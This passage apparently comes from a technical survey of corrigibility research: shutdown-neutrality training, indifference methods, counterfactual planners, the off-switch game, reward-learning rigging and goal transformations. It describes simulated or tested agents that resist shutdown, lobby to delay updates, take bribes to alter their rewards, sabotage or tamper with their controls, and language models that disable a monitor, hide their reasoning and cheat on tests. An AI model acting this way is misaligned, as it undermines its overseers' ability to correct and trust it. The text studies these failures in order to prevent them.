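In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes changing the agent's preferences rather than removing shutdown from its predictions. The agent should prefer one trajectory to another only if both are the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. It prefers storing 4 crates to storing 3 before a shutdown at step four, and 10 to 9 before a shutdown at step ten. But it has no preference between storing 4 crates before the shutdown at step four and 9 before the one at step ten, so it chooses between them at random.

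Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent will be neutral about when it shuts down, meaning it never gives anything up to make one shutdown time more likely than another. Suppose the crate robot's lock sometimes fails, so the power may go off at step four or step ten whatever the robot does.

| If the power goes off at | Work on | Spend a step on the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 4 crates | 3 crates |
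| Step 10 | 10 crates | 9 crates |

An ordinary planner would weight the rows by their probabilities and might choose the lock because it makes the second row more likely. A neutral agent compares the options within each row, finds the lock worse in both, and keeps working. It behaves as if it could not affect its chance of being switched off.

#### How the training works

The training method makes an agent repeat the same small task many times without remembering what it did before. In the version that Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe, collecting a coin of value $c$ in round $i$ earns

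$$r=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, and $\lambda$ is a constant such as 0.9. Dividing by $m$ makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The other factor discourages repetition. If there are two lengths and the agent chose the short one in both of its first two rounds, its third-round reward is multiplied by 0.9 for another short run and by about 1.11 for a long one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose at random and then do as well as it can in the time available.

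The experiments score neutrality by how evenly an agent divides its choices between two lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split. They score usefulness by the share of available reward the agent collects, given the length it chose.

#### Results in small grids

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried the method on simple agents that each learned a single grid. These agents became both useful and neutral. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids of up to five by five squares and tested them on 200 new ones. Each grid contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown.

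With two standard learning algorithms, the specially trained agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, compared with 0 for agents trained on coins alone. They also scored 0.74 for usefulness, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the coin-only agents. The coin-only agents did better on the training grids, so choosing at random probably reduced overfitting.

#### Results with language models

Cullen and colleagues' first results for language models partly reflected the order in which the prompts listed the options. In October 2026 they published new experiments with four models, in which they randomized the order and let the models reason before answering. The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes 2,048 training prompts, most of which offered a better and a worse piece of work at each of two shutdown times. On new kinds of task, the trained models almost always chose the better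 piece of work and scored 0.65 to 0.88 for neutrality, while models given ordinary fine-tuning scored at most 0.06 for neutrality.

A harder test measured whether the models would accept a lower score at each shutdown time to make a later shutdown more likely, an option the training prompts never offered. In one example, a model writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, where the brief scores 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, where it scores 9, for an average of 5.1. If the model spends time on a script that makes the late shutdown more likely, the chances become 25% and 75% but the scores fall to 1 and 7, for an average of 5.5. A neutral agent would decline despite the higher average. The table gives the share of answers that accepted lower scores to influence shutdown, in the main test and in a second test where doing so raised the average score only slightly.

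| Model | Main test: ordinary fine-tuning | Main test: neutrality training | Small gain: ordinary fine-tuning | Small gain: neutrality training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training changed all four models, and did not just make them more random. They still influenced shutdown in at least 94% of answers when doing so improved the work without any sacrifice, and in at most 8% when it only made things worse. But on the main test, every model still made a sacrifice to postpone shutdown in about two thirds of its answers or more. A neutral agent would refuse to do this however large the gain, whereas these models refused more often when the gain was small. They seem to still value a longer run, but less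 than before. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions about shutdown, not acting while someone tried to switch them off.

#### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that a longer run is often better for everyone, and that a neutral agent gives up this benefit. In one of the grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown, or press the delay button and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always gets 4, while a neutral one, which splits its runs evenly between the two lengths, averages 3. If the distant coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. The number of coins lost has no upper limit, although with an even split between two lengths the agent always averages at least half of the best result. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be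 useful in the ordinary sense, a claim Cullen and colleagues plan to test.

Being neutral about shutdown could be a problem for a robot that needs to recharge. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggests training agents on choices such as whether to use resources to stay operational. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral crate robot has no more reason to take a step to recharge than to take one to lock the operators out, so designers would have to treat the two differently in training. Holtman's agent avoids this difficulty because it ignores only the button when it plans, and still predicts that a flat battery would stop it.

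Neutrality doesn't guarantee that Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement is met either. A reply in the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that a neutral agent would create other agents if that helped it at every possible shutdown time. It adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that the agent would not give anything up to hide its actions from people who might switch it off.

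## Can a planner be built to disregard coming edits, and at what price?

Most latent planners disregard coming edits only because of how they search, and adding a critic or a hierarchy can change that. Engineers who want to rely on this behaviour have to build it in. They can compensate the planner for any loss an edit would cause, or have it plan as if edits didn't affect its score. Both methods produce the same actions and share most of their drawbacks.

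### Compensating the planner

*Proper value learning through indifference* treats a change of values as a loss that can be compensated. For example, Gandhi, judging by his present values, expects to do far more good as himself than as a mass murderer. If someone compensated him for exactly that difference, he would neither gain nor lose by agreeing to become one. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) adapted this idea to agents that pursue one goal until the change and another afterwards, and that gain nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

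Researchers call these techniques indifference methods. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, point out that the methods need only simple changes to the agent's reward, so engineers can apply them even to a reward too complicated for people to understand. The indifference should also persist no matter how capable the agent becomes.

In one example, a robot is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later sell drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot earns more if more people have wristbands, so it gives one to everybody. One solution is to reward each sale according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot can't influence the answer, so it stops handing out extra wristbands. This solution doesn't suit edits, because operators want the agent to follow their actual decisions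 rather than the ones they would have made in other circumstances.

With compensation, the operators' actual decision still takes effect. The future-scored crate robot preferred to bring the edit forward when blue crates were worth 2 points each. Suppose the robot now receives a balancing term when the edit arrives, which adds the points it could still have earned from red crates and subtracts the points it can still earn from blue ones.

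| Plan | Red crates | Blue crates | Balancing term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on | 4 | 12 | 6 − 12 = −6 | 10 |
| Spend a step blocking the edit | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Spend a step bringing the edit forward | 0 | 18 | 9 − 18 = −9 | 9 |

The points for blue crates cancel out, so continuing to work scores 10 however many points the new cost gives. Operators no longer have to choose a new cost that is exactly as rewarding as the old one.

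### The container and the payload

Holtman builds this compensation into a reward function with two parts. The payload reward function is the replaceable part, which operators send through the input terminal. A fixed container reward function surrounds it, and the agent maximizes the container's total. At each step the container pays

$$R_{\text{container}}=i(x,x')+V_p(s)-V_i(s).$$

Here $i$ is the payload now at the terminal, and $p$ is the payload that was there one step earlier. The payload scores the change from $x$ to $x'$, which are the states of the rest of the world before and after the step. $V_p(s)$ is the total that an optimal planner could expect from the full state $s$ if $p$ stayed in force forever, and $V_i(s)$ is the same for $i$. On most steps $i$ and $p$ are equal, so the last two terms cancel.

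Holtman proves two properties of this agent. Property S1 is that it always takes the action that would be best if the present payload were never going to change. In this respect it behaves like an edit-ignoring planner, even though its reward refers to both payloads. Property S2 is that its choice doesn't depend on who or what controls the terminal's future signals. If the present payload and everything else are the same, the agent takes the same action whether the terminal is controlled by careful engineers or a random number generator.

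The proofs require the terminal to report the previous payload correctly. S2 also requires that the payload signal inside the agent's computer affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. A second machine that read the signal directly and reacted to it would break this condition.

The compensation is easy to get wrong. *indifference utility functions* calculates it by comparing the average outcome if the change goes through after someone presses the button with the average outcome if the change fails. The change must have a small chance of failing, because otherwise the second average is undefined. Soares and colleagues examined a related term that takes the average over futures in which nobody presses the button. Holtman simulated an agent with that term in a car factory, where it could gamble on doubling one step's output. If it lost, it produced nothing for that step,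 and a mechanical arm pressed the button. The agent gambled even with a 30% chance of winning, because after a loss the term compensated it as if it had won.

Holtman's own term starts from the state after the gamble, so it doesn't make up for what the agent loses by gambling. An agent with this term gambles only if its chance of winning is at least even, and it ignores the fact that losing presses the button. An agent without compensation, which had an incentive to postpone the press, refused the same gamble at a 60% chance of winning and accepted it at 70%.

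### Planning in a world where edits do nothing

Compensation and disbelief can have the same effect on behaviour. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare an agent that is certain a coin will land tails with one whose reward is constant if it lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, since the second agent loses nothing if the coin lands heads.

Holtman uses this kind of disbelief in counterfactual planning. The same approach underlies the safety-interlock agent, which plans in an imagined world without a working stop button. In the version for edits, called ITC, the terminal's signal can still change in the imagined future, but the change affects neither how the agent scores that future nor which actions it imagines taking. When a new payload arrives, the agent uses it for the whole of its next plan.

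According to Holtman, ITC behaves exactly like the compensated agent, but its safety properties are easier to see. In a diagram of the imagined world, no path leads from the terminal's future signals to the score. The compensated agent also has to calculate the value of two futures whenever the payload changes, which could cause problems if the system can only estimate those values. Suppose the crate robot expects 2 points per blue crate, but its balancing term uses an estimate of 1.5. Continuing to work then scores 4 + 12 + 6 − 9 = 13, and bringing the edit forward scores 18 + 9 − 13.5 = 13.5, so the robot again has a reason to hurry the edit.

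For the planners in this report, counterfactual planning restricts what the score may depend on. It requires engineers to train a critic only on imagined futures in which the present cost stays in force. If lower-level controllers read the cost, the world model should take the cost as a separate input, which the planner holds at its present value throughout the imagined future. The controllers in the plan then keep fetching red crates. As before, this doesn't help with a warehouse worker who has heard about the switch.

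Holtman also describes a learning version of the compensated agent. Its world model predicts the terminal's signal separately from everything else. S2 holds within that model from the moment the agent is switched on, because it depends on how the agent calculates its score, not on how well it has learned to predict. Holtman adds, without giving a proof, that the agent would behave the same way if it always predicted that the signal would stay as it is. The learning version is only a design, and the simulated agents know their world perfectly. Holtman argues that engineers could build counterfactual planners by modifying existing learning systems that plan with a world model.

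### The car factory

Holtman compares a compensated agent with an ordinary one in a simulated factory that runs for 25 steps. At each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby the public. A petrol car scores 2 points and an electric car scores 1. After the sixth step, people who have come to prefer electric cars send a new payload, under which each petrol car scores −2.

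The ordinary agent uses the same container without the balancing term, so it is a future-scored planner. It earns 20 points per step from petrol cars before the update and 10 points per step from electric cars afterwards. Each step of lobbying loses it 2 points, and each step of delay gains it 10. The agent's influence is the number of steps by which each act of lobbying delays the update.

| Influence | Ordinary agent | Compensated agent |
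|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't lobby | Doesn't lobby |
| 0.2 | Lobbies once and gains one step | Doesn't lobby |
| 0.6 | Lobbies at most steps and delays the update to about step 15 | Doesn't lobby |
| 1 | Delays the update until the factory's last step | Doesn't lobby |
| 2 or 5 | Lobbies now and then, and the update never comes | Doesn't lobby |

The compensated agent builds petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric cars, however much influence it has. If people later change their minds and send the old payload again, it goes back to building petrol cars, even if that harms them.

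#### When people might attack the factory

In a second simulated world, the compensated agent does sometimes lobby. If the factory keeps building petrol cars for three steps after the update, people conclude that the terminal is broken and attack the factory, destroying the machinery for petrol cars but not the machinery for electric ones. The attack never happens in the simulation, because the agent actually switches to electric cars as soon as the update arrives. But before the update, it plans as if it will keep building petrol cars, so it expects an attack and has a reason to lobby for a later update, which would delay the attack.

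The agent lobbies before the update when its influence is between 0.4 and 0.8, but not when it is at most 0.3 or at least 1. Holtman traces the lobbying to the imagined attack but doesn't explain these limits, though the numbers in the simulation suggest an explanation.

The lower limit depends on timing. An agent that lobbies loses 2 points now and gains 10 points times its influence later, when the attack would otherwise have come. In Holtman's earlier simulations, each step counted for 0.9 as much as the one before. An agent with an influence of 0.3 gains 3 points later, and if the same discount applies here, that outweighs 2 points now only when the attack is less than four steps away. By then the imagined update has already happened, so the agent plans to lobby after the update, and the real agent never carries out that part of the plan. With an influence of 0.4, the gain is 4 points,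 which outweighs 2 points now even when the attack is six steps away, so the agent starts lobbying before the update. These figures are approximate because the simulation only moves events by whole steps.

If the agent's influence $L$ is 1, the upper limit, it gains nothing by lobbying before the update, because lobbying at every step afterwards holds off the attack until the factory closes. If $L$ is lower, lobbying at every step after the update would stretch the three steps before the attack to about $3/(1-L)$. For $L = 0.8$ this is 15 steps, but the factory has 19 steps left after the update, so it is worth starting before the update.

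Holtman finds it encouraging that the lobbying disappears as the agent becomes more powerful. But in this example, a powerful agent holds back only because it expects lobbying to work just as well after the update. If it expected people to stop listening once they had sent the new payload, it would have a reason to lobby before then.

Holtman also suggests discouraging an agent from starting fights by giving the people in its imagined world powerful weapons that real people lack, but warns that the same mechanism could then make ITC more dangerous. The imagined people's terminal doesn't work, so they may turn to force, and an agent that expects a stronger attack has more reason to prevent it.

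### What the planner gives up

A planner that disregards edits also fails to prepare for them. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies under the current rules until they change. Project managers sometimes want the same blindness, because a team that plans as if nobody will cancel its project won't spend its budget lobbying against cancellation.

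In one simulation, the factory makes 10 petrol cars per step and can give up a step of production to add machinery that raises output to 16. The update comes after step 6. Adding the machinery at step 4 loses 10 cars but produces 12 extra before the update. Adding it at step 5 produces only 6 extra, and adding it at step 6 produces none. Because its plan includes many more steps of petrol production, the compensated agent adds the machinery even at step 6 and never uses it.

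The agent also invests too little in its next goal. Holtman offers it a new production line that would double its output of electric cars to 20 per step. The agent declines because 20 electric cars score no more under its current payload than the 10 petrol cars it can already build.

Maintenance has the same problem. In another simulation, the electric-car machinery breaks permanently at step 10 unless the agent services it at step 3. The compensated agent skips the service, builds electric cars for a few steps after the update, and then has nothing to do for the rest of the run. Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points that applies if the factory's capacity to make electric cars, as scored by the next payload, falls below a minimum. With this penalty, the agent does the maintenance. The penalty doesn't depend on when the update comes, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

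The penalty protects only the abilities it lists. A factory that might later make paperclips needs another penalty term to cover making them, and Holtman proposes a long list of such terms for many possible goals. Designers then have to anticipate future edits, which a replaceable cost was supposed to make unnecessary. Operators can at least revise the list through the terminal, because the terms are part of the payload. But the list doesn't stop the agent from overinvesting in its present goal.

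Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90% of the compensation, so that it took some account of the update. In this simulation the agent could build a second petrol-car line, either one that obeys a stop signal or an equally expensive one that doesn't. With full compensation, it had no preference between them. With 90%, it chose the line that obeys the signal, but it also started lobbying again. Reducing the compensation makes the agent prepare better for edits but also gives it a reason to influence them.

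#### The terminal as spare parts

Although the agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, it may still have a use for the terminal's metal and electronics. Holtman points out that an agent making paperclips might take the terminal apart for scrap or spare parts. The suggested precautions are to put the terminal far from the factory and to give the agent an easier-to-get supply of the same materials nearby.

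Even a small difference in output can decide whether an indifferent agent tampers with the terminal, because the agent has no other reason to leave it alone. In one of Holtman's simulations, the agent could disable the button at step 3. If disabling it reduced that step's output by 1%, the agent left the button alone. If disabling or pressing it increased the output by 1%, the agent did so.

Operators can reduce this risk by treating a missing signal as a press of the button. In Holtman's design, a control centre regularly sends a signed message that lets the agent keep its present goal, and the agent changes its goal if the messages stop. Dismantling the receiver for parts would then trigger the change instead of preventing it. To keep its present goal without permission, the agent would have to forge the messages by breaking the encryption or stealing the key.

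### Preserving the container

The agent in Holtman's corrigibility paper can foresee changes to its whole reward function, including the fixed part, called the container. It therefore still has the usual reason to preserve its goal, which is now the container. In simulations, it rejects any change to its reward function that would make it behave differently by the standards of the existing one. This is useful as long as the container is right, because the agent then protects the rule that makes it accept new payloads.

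A large enough bribe defeats this protection. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes its balancing term. The agent refuses 4 cars but accepts 6, and then lobbies against the update. Adding a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raises the necessary bribe to 5,006 cars. But a very large penalty can make an agent devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from unlikely accidents such as meteorite strikes. It also makes extortion easier, because the agent would hand over a few cars to avoid even a slight risk that someone changes its reward function.

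If the container is wrong, operators can't correct it through the terminal, which only replaces the payload. Holtman found such a mistake in an early version of the balancing term. After an update, the term subtracts what an imagined agent with only the new reward function would earn, so the real agent can gain by making the imagined one less productive. In the simulation, it built a device that would sabotage electric-car production if it detected an agent with only the new reward function. The device never acted against the real agent, which still had the container, but it lowered the amount the term subtracted. The agent then lobbied for an earlier update to collect the extra compensation sooner.

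Holtman found this loophole after failing to complete a proof, and closed it by giving the imagined agent's computer the same reward function as the real agent's. The repair was easy because the agent existed only in a simulator. A deployed agent would use the flawed container to evaluate the repair, expect to lose the extra compensation, and so have a reason to resist.

Counterfactual planners such as ITC have a different weakness because they have little reason to avoid damaging their own hardware. Their imagined actions come directly from their search, so their score hardly depends on whether their computer still works. This also gives them little reason to resist a change to their software. Holtman describes an agent whose reward comes from a sensor that counts paperclips. The agent might break into its own computer to write a higher count where the sensor's readings arrive, and destroy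 other parts of the machine in the process.

To discourage this, Holtman proposes a cap on the reward from the sensor and a penalty that applies if anything comes too close to the computer. Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of tampering without setting off the alarm. A penalty of 200 times the largest possible gain is enough to deter it, because the 1% chance of setting off the alarm makes the expected penalty twice that gain. In this design the cap and the penalty are part of the payload, so operators have to include them in every new cost they send.

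## Can a planner expect edits and still welcome them?

The compensated agent in the car factory left the operators alone, but it also neglected the machines it would need after their update. An agent that foresaw the update and had a reason to want it could leave the operators alone and still prepare. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes one way to give an agent a positive reason to let people intervene, which is to make it uncertain about its own goal and let it learn the goal from them.

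### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that aims to give a human what she wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. They build on their earlier framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot and a human share a goal that only the human knows, and the robot infers it from her behaviour.

The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

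Suppose the crate robot is considering moving everything in one bay outdoors. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the move would help (worth 10) and a 40% chance that it would do damage (worth −10). Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, and the human knows which case is true, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

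For an action of unknown value $U$ and a human who always decides correctly, the general formula for this gain is

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}.$$

In the example, the two quantities are 6 and 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Her decision gives the robot free information about which it is.

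The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can become negative if the human makes mistakes. If the robot assigns probability $p$ to the plan being good, and the human decides wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth $10(p-e)$ and acting is worth $10(2p-1)$.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Wait; human never errs | Wait; human errs 10% of the time |
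|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

A robot that favours its plan waits only if the human errs less often than it expects to be wrong itself, that is, if $e<1-p$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. They find that

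$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction}).$$

Here $\dot\pi$ measures how sharply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overrode its best guess at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a car should sometimes act on such a calculation. For example, when a car is driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, its task is clear, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

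Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants defers more but achieves less, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. If the robot could get that information elsewhere, it might disable the switch, get the information, and then decide for itself.

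Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove similar results for robots that learn from people's stated preferences. When the human sometimes errs, the robot will stay under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty explicitly, which a standard neural network that outputs a single best estimate does not do. They also note that people often can't rank two options. If a questionnaire forces a choice, people may answer differently on different days, and the robot will underestimate their reliability.

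### When the robot has the wrong model of people

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much damage one programming mistake can do. A robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into 54. The faulty robot values the risky path at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky path whatever the human says.

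An off switch on the risky path makes no difference, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. One robot in twenty ends up with −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

The average result rises to 0.9 if engineers hard-code the shutdown command so that the robot can't disobey it. The human can then order the safe path and shut down any robot that takes the other one. But the faulty robot goes around the place where the command works if it can. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, and should work even if the robot's model of people is wrong.

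An ordinary planning loop comes close to welcoming edits it expects, because a new cost takes effect at the input terminal whether or not the system is persuaded by it. But a system that treats the new cost as evidence about what people want can weigh it and disagree. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) make the same criticism and add that no algorithm at the time gave systems a reason to accept corrections across plausible toy examples.

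It is also unclear whether trained systems will be uncertain about their goals. Clark conjectures that they will usually treat their goals as settled. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that training that rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown could make systems stably willing to accept correction. Clark acknowledges that no result decides between the two views. A replaceable cost module normally holds one definite cost at a time, so a planner that uses it has a settled goal by design.

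### Learning a goal without steering it

An agent that learns its goal from people while pursuing it may try to get a convenient answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's goal is easy to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable because the agent can push it towards the goal it prefers.

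Rigging can be wasteful whichever goal is right. Suppose the father is in the next room and visiting the mother loses the child 3 points under either goal. The child still makes the journey, because it ends up with 7 points instead of 1.

A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the average of the goals it might end up with. An agent can still manipulate such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want its opponent to win instead. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent switches goals.

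The stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning the right goal depends only on facts the agent can't change. If both parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals their shared opinion. Edits from human operators will often fail this test, because what operators type depends on what they have seen and heard, and the system can affect both.

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to meet the condition. In the first, direct learning, the agent treats the intended goal as a fixed unknown and each edit as evidence about it. In the second, the agent pursues a counterfactual reward function, the one people would have given it if it had followed some harmless fixed policy. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, that policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that it would have been told to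 collect diamonds, so it collects them.

Under assumptions like those for the edit-accounting agent, neither design gives the agent a reason to steer the edit towards an easier goal. The agent's only reason to influence an edit is to make it more informative.

#### Pressing people for information

Suppose the crate robot assigns a 60% chance to people wanting red crates and a 40% chance to their wanting blue ones. The operators will announce the colour after four steps. If the robot stores red crates until then, it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 useful crates. If it spends a step blocking the announcement and then stores red crates, it expects only 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. But if it spends its first step getting an operator to announce the colour at once, it is certain to store 9 useful crates.

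This robot interrupts the operators whenever it is less than 75% sure of the colour. A question about crates is harmless, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with this motive might interrogate people forcefully. Thorstad drops the usual requirement that agents never bring about a shutdown request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage one. That is a good reason to let agents seek correction, but it doesn't limit how hard they may press for it.

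#### Disregarding a real edit

A direct learner ignores any edit it considers uninformative. This is useful if an operator mistypes, but dangerous if the agent misunderstands its operators. The agent can't learn from experience how edits relate to the intended goal, because it never observes that goal. Designers have to specify the relationship, and specifying it wrongly can have the effects Carey describes.

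A counterfactual agent can learn how people respond, but it may ignore an edit that they would not have made under the harmless policy. Suppose that policy is to wait beside the operators' desk. The crate robot instead stacks crates against a fire door, so the operators send a cost that penalizes blocked doors. They would not have sent that cost if the robot had waited, so the robot ignores it. The agent is therefore most likely to ignore corrections to its own unexpected behaviour.

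As a fallback, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent plan as if its learning process will never change. The agent then has no reason to stop operators from replacing that process with one that always returns the currently stored cost. The replaceable module would hold a method for learning the goal, and operators could switch to an ordinary cost if the method failed.

### When people's preferences change

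Uninfluenceable learning assumes there is a fixed answer to what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when preferences change and the system can change them. In one example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. But it converts him, and each later one scores 100. If the system scores every step by what Bob wants at that moment, converting him yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps.

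Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person's, as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on improving preferences and can still reward influence |
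| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must leave the course of preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Can still reward influence, and limits capability |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that designers choose | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can change the person anyway |
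| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | Every version of the person that could arise | Often permits only inaction |

The initial-reward objective resembles a planner that scores the future by its present cost. A system with this objective can still have a reason to influence people, even though their later opinions don't count. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, so the system encourages him to become one. He then finds that he hates it and scores each further step at −10, but the system keeps pushing him to write.

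Real-time reward resembles the future-scored planner, except that the person changes instead of the cost module. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that real-time reward creates an incentive to influence the person if the horizon is long enough and the changed preferences yield a higher average reward. Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, a recommender that optimizes only one step ahead favors clickbait, because its objective leaves out the later loss of trust.

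Frequent edits don't solve the problem either. If the system converts Bob to conspiracy theories before the operators next ask what he wants, he will ask for more of them, and the new cost will accurately reflect his answer.

These examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. The system in each example also knows everyone's preferences perfectly, so better information would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

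### Goals built to accept updates

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* takes a different approach, which doesn't require the agent to care about what people want. It converts almost any goal into one that accepts updates. First, the agent gets a free option to refuse updates whenever it acts, so it gains nothing by spending effort to prevent them. Then it receives a new reward for each action:

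$$R_C(s,a)=Q_G(s,\,a\text{ with updates refused})+\delta\times[\text{the agent accepts updates}].$$

$Q_G$ is the total the agent could expect under its original goal $G$, and $\delta$ is a small bonus. The agent gets this reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and it considers no later rewards.

Suppose the operators will switch the crate robot from red crates to blue after four steps, and $\delta$ is 0.5.

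| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work on, refuse the edit | 10 | 10 |
| Work on, accept the edit | 4 | 10.5 |
| Spend a step blocking, refuse any edit | 9 | 9 |
| Spend a step blocking, accept any edit | 9 | 9.5 |

The robot keeps working and accepts the edit. It has no reason to provoke one, because it receives the bonus for being willing to accept an edit, whether or not one arrives.

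Hudson proves that the agent performs as well as one with the original goal until somebody requests an update. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't concern the agent's own goals, and that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. Preventing an update must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or the agent may do it by chance. An extended version penalizes the creation of agents that don't accept updates, but it needs a list of the actions that would create them.

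The guarantee covers only updates that come through designated channels. Suppose the operators would cut the power after the fifth step if the robot refused their edit. Continuing to work and refusing the edit would then be worth only 5, while spending a step to secure the power switch would be worth 9. The transformed robot therefore secures the switch, even though it would have accepted the edit. Because it also chooses its work as if it would refuse updates, it would prepare for them no better than Holtman's factory agent.

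In one of Hudson's grid experiments, an agent had to cross a square that requested shutdown 90% of the time. Transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one version of the grid and 92% in the other. Agents trained in four other ways, including some that received a large reward for shutting down, accepted it in less than 10% of runs.

Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the prompt told the models that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in 92% of cases. These results show that the models followed a description of the goal, but not that training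 would instil it.

#### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five utility terms, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the safety terms.

For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and every irreversible step is penalized by at least 0.5. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval loses 146 points. In return, the agent could gain at most 84 from the truthfulness term, 41 from avoiding irreversible effects and 20 from the task, or 145 in total. If operators loaded a new task cost with every value doubled, the total would rise to 165, so they would have to rescale the new cost or change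 the weights.

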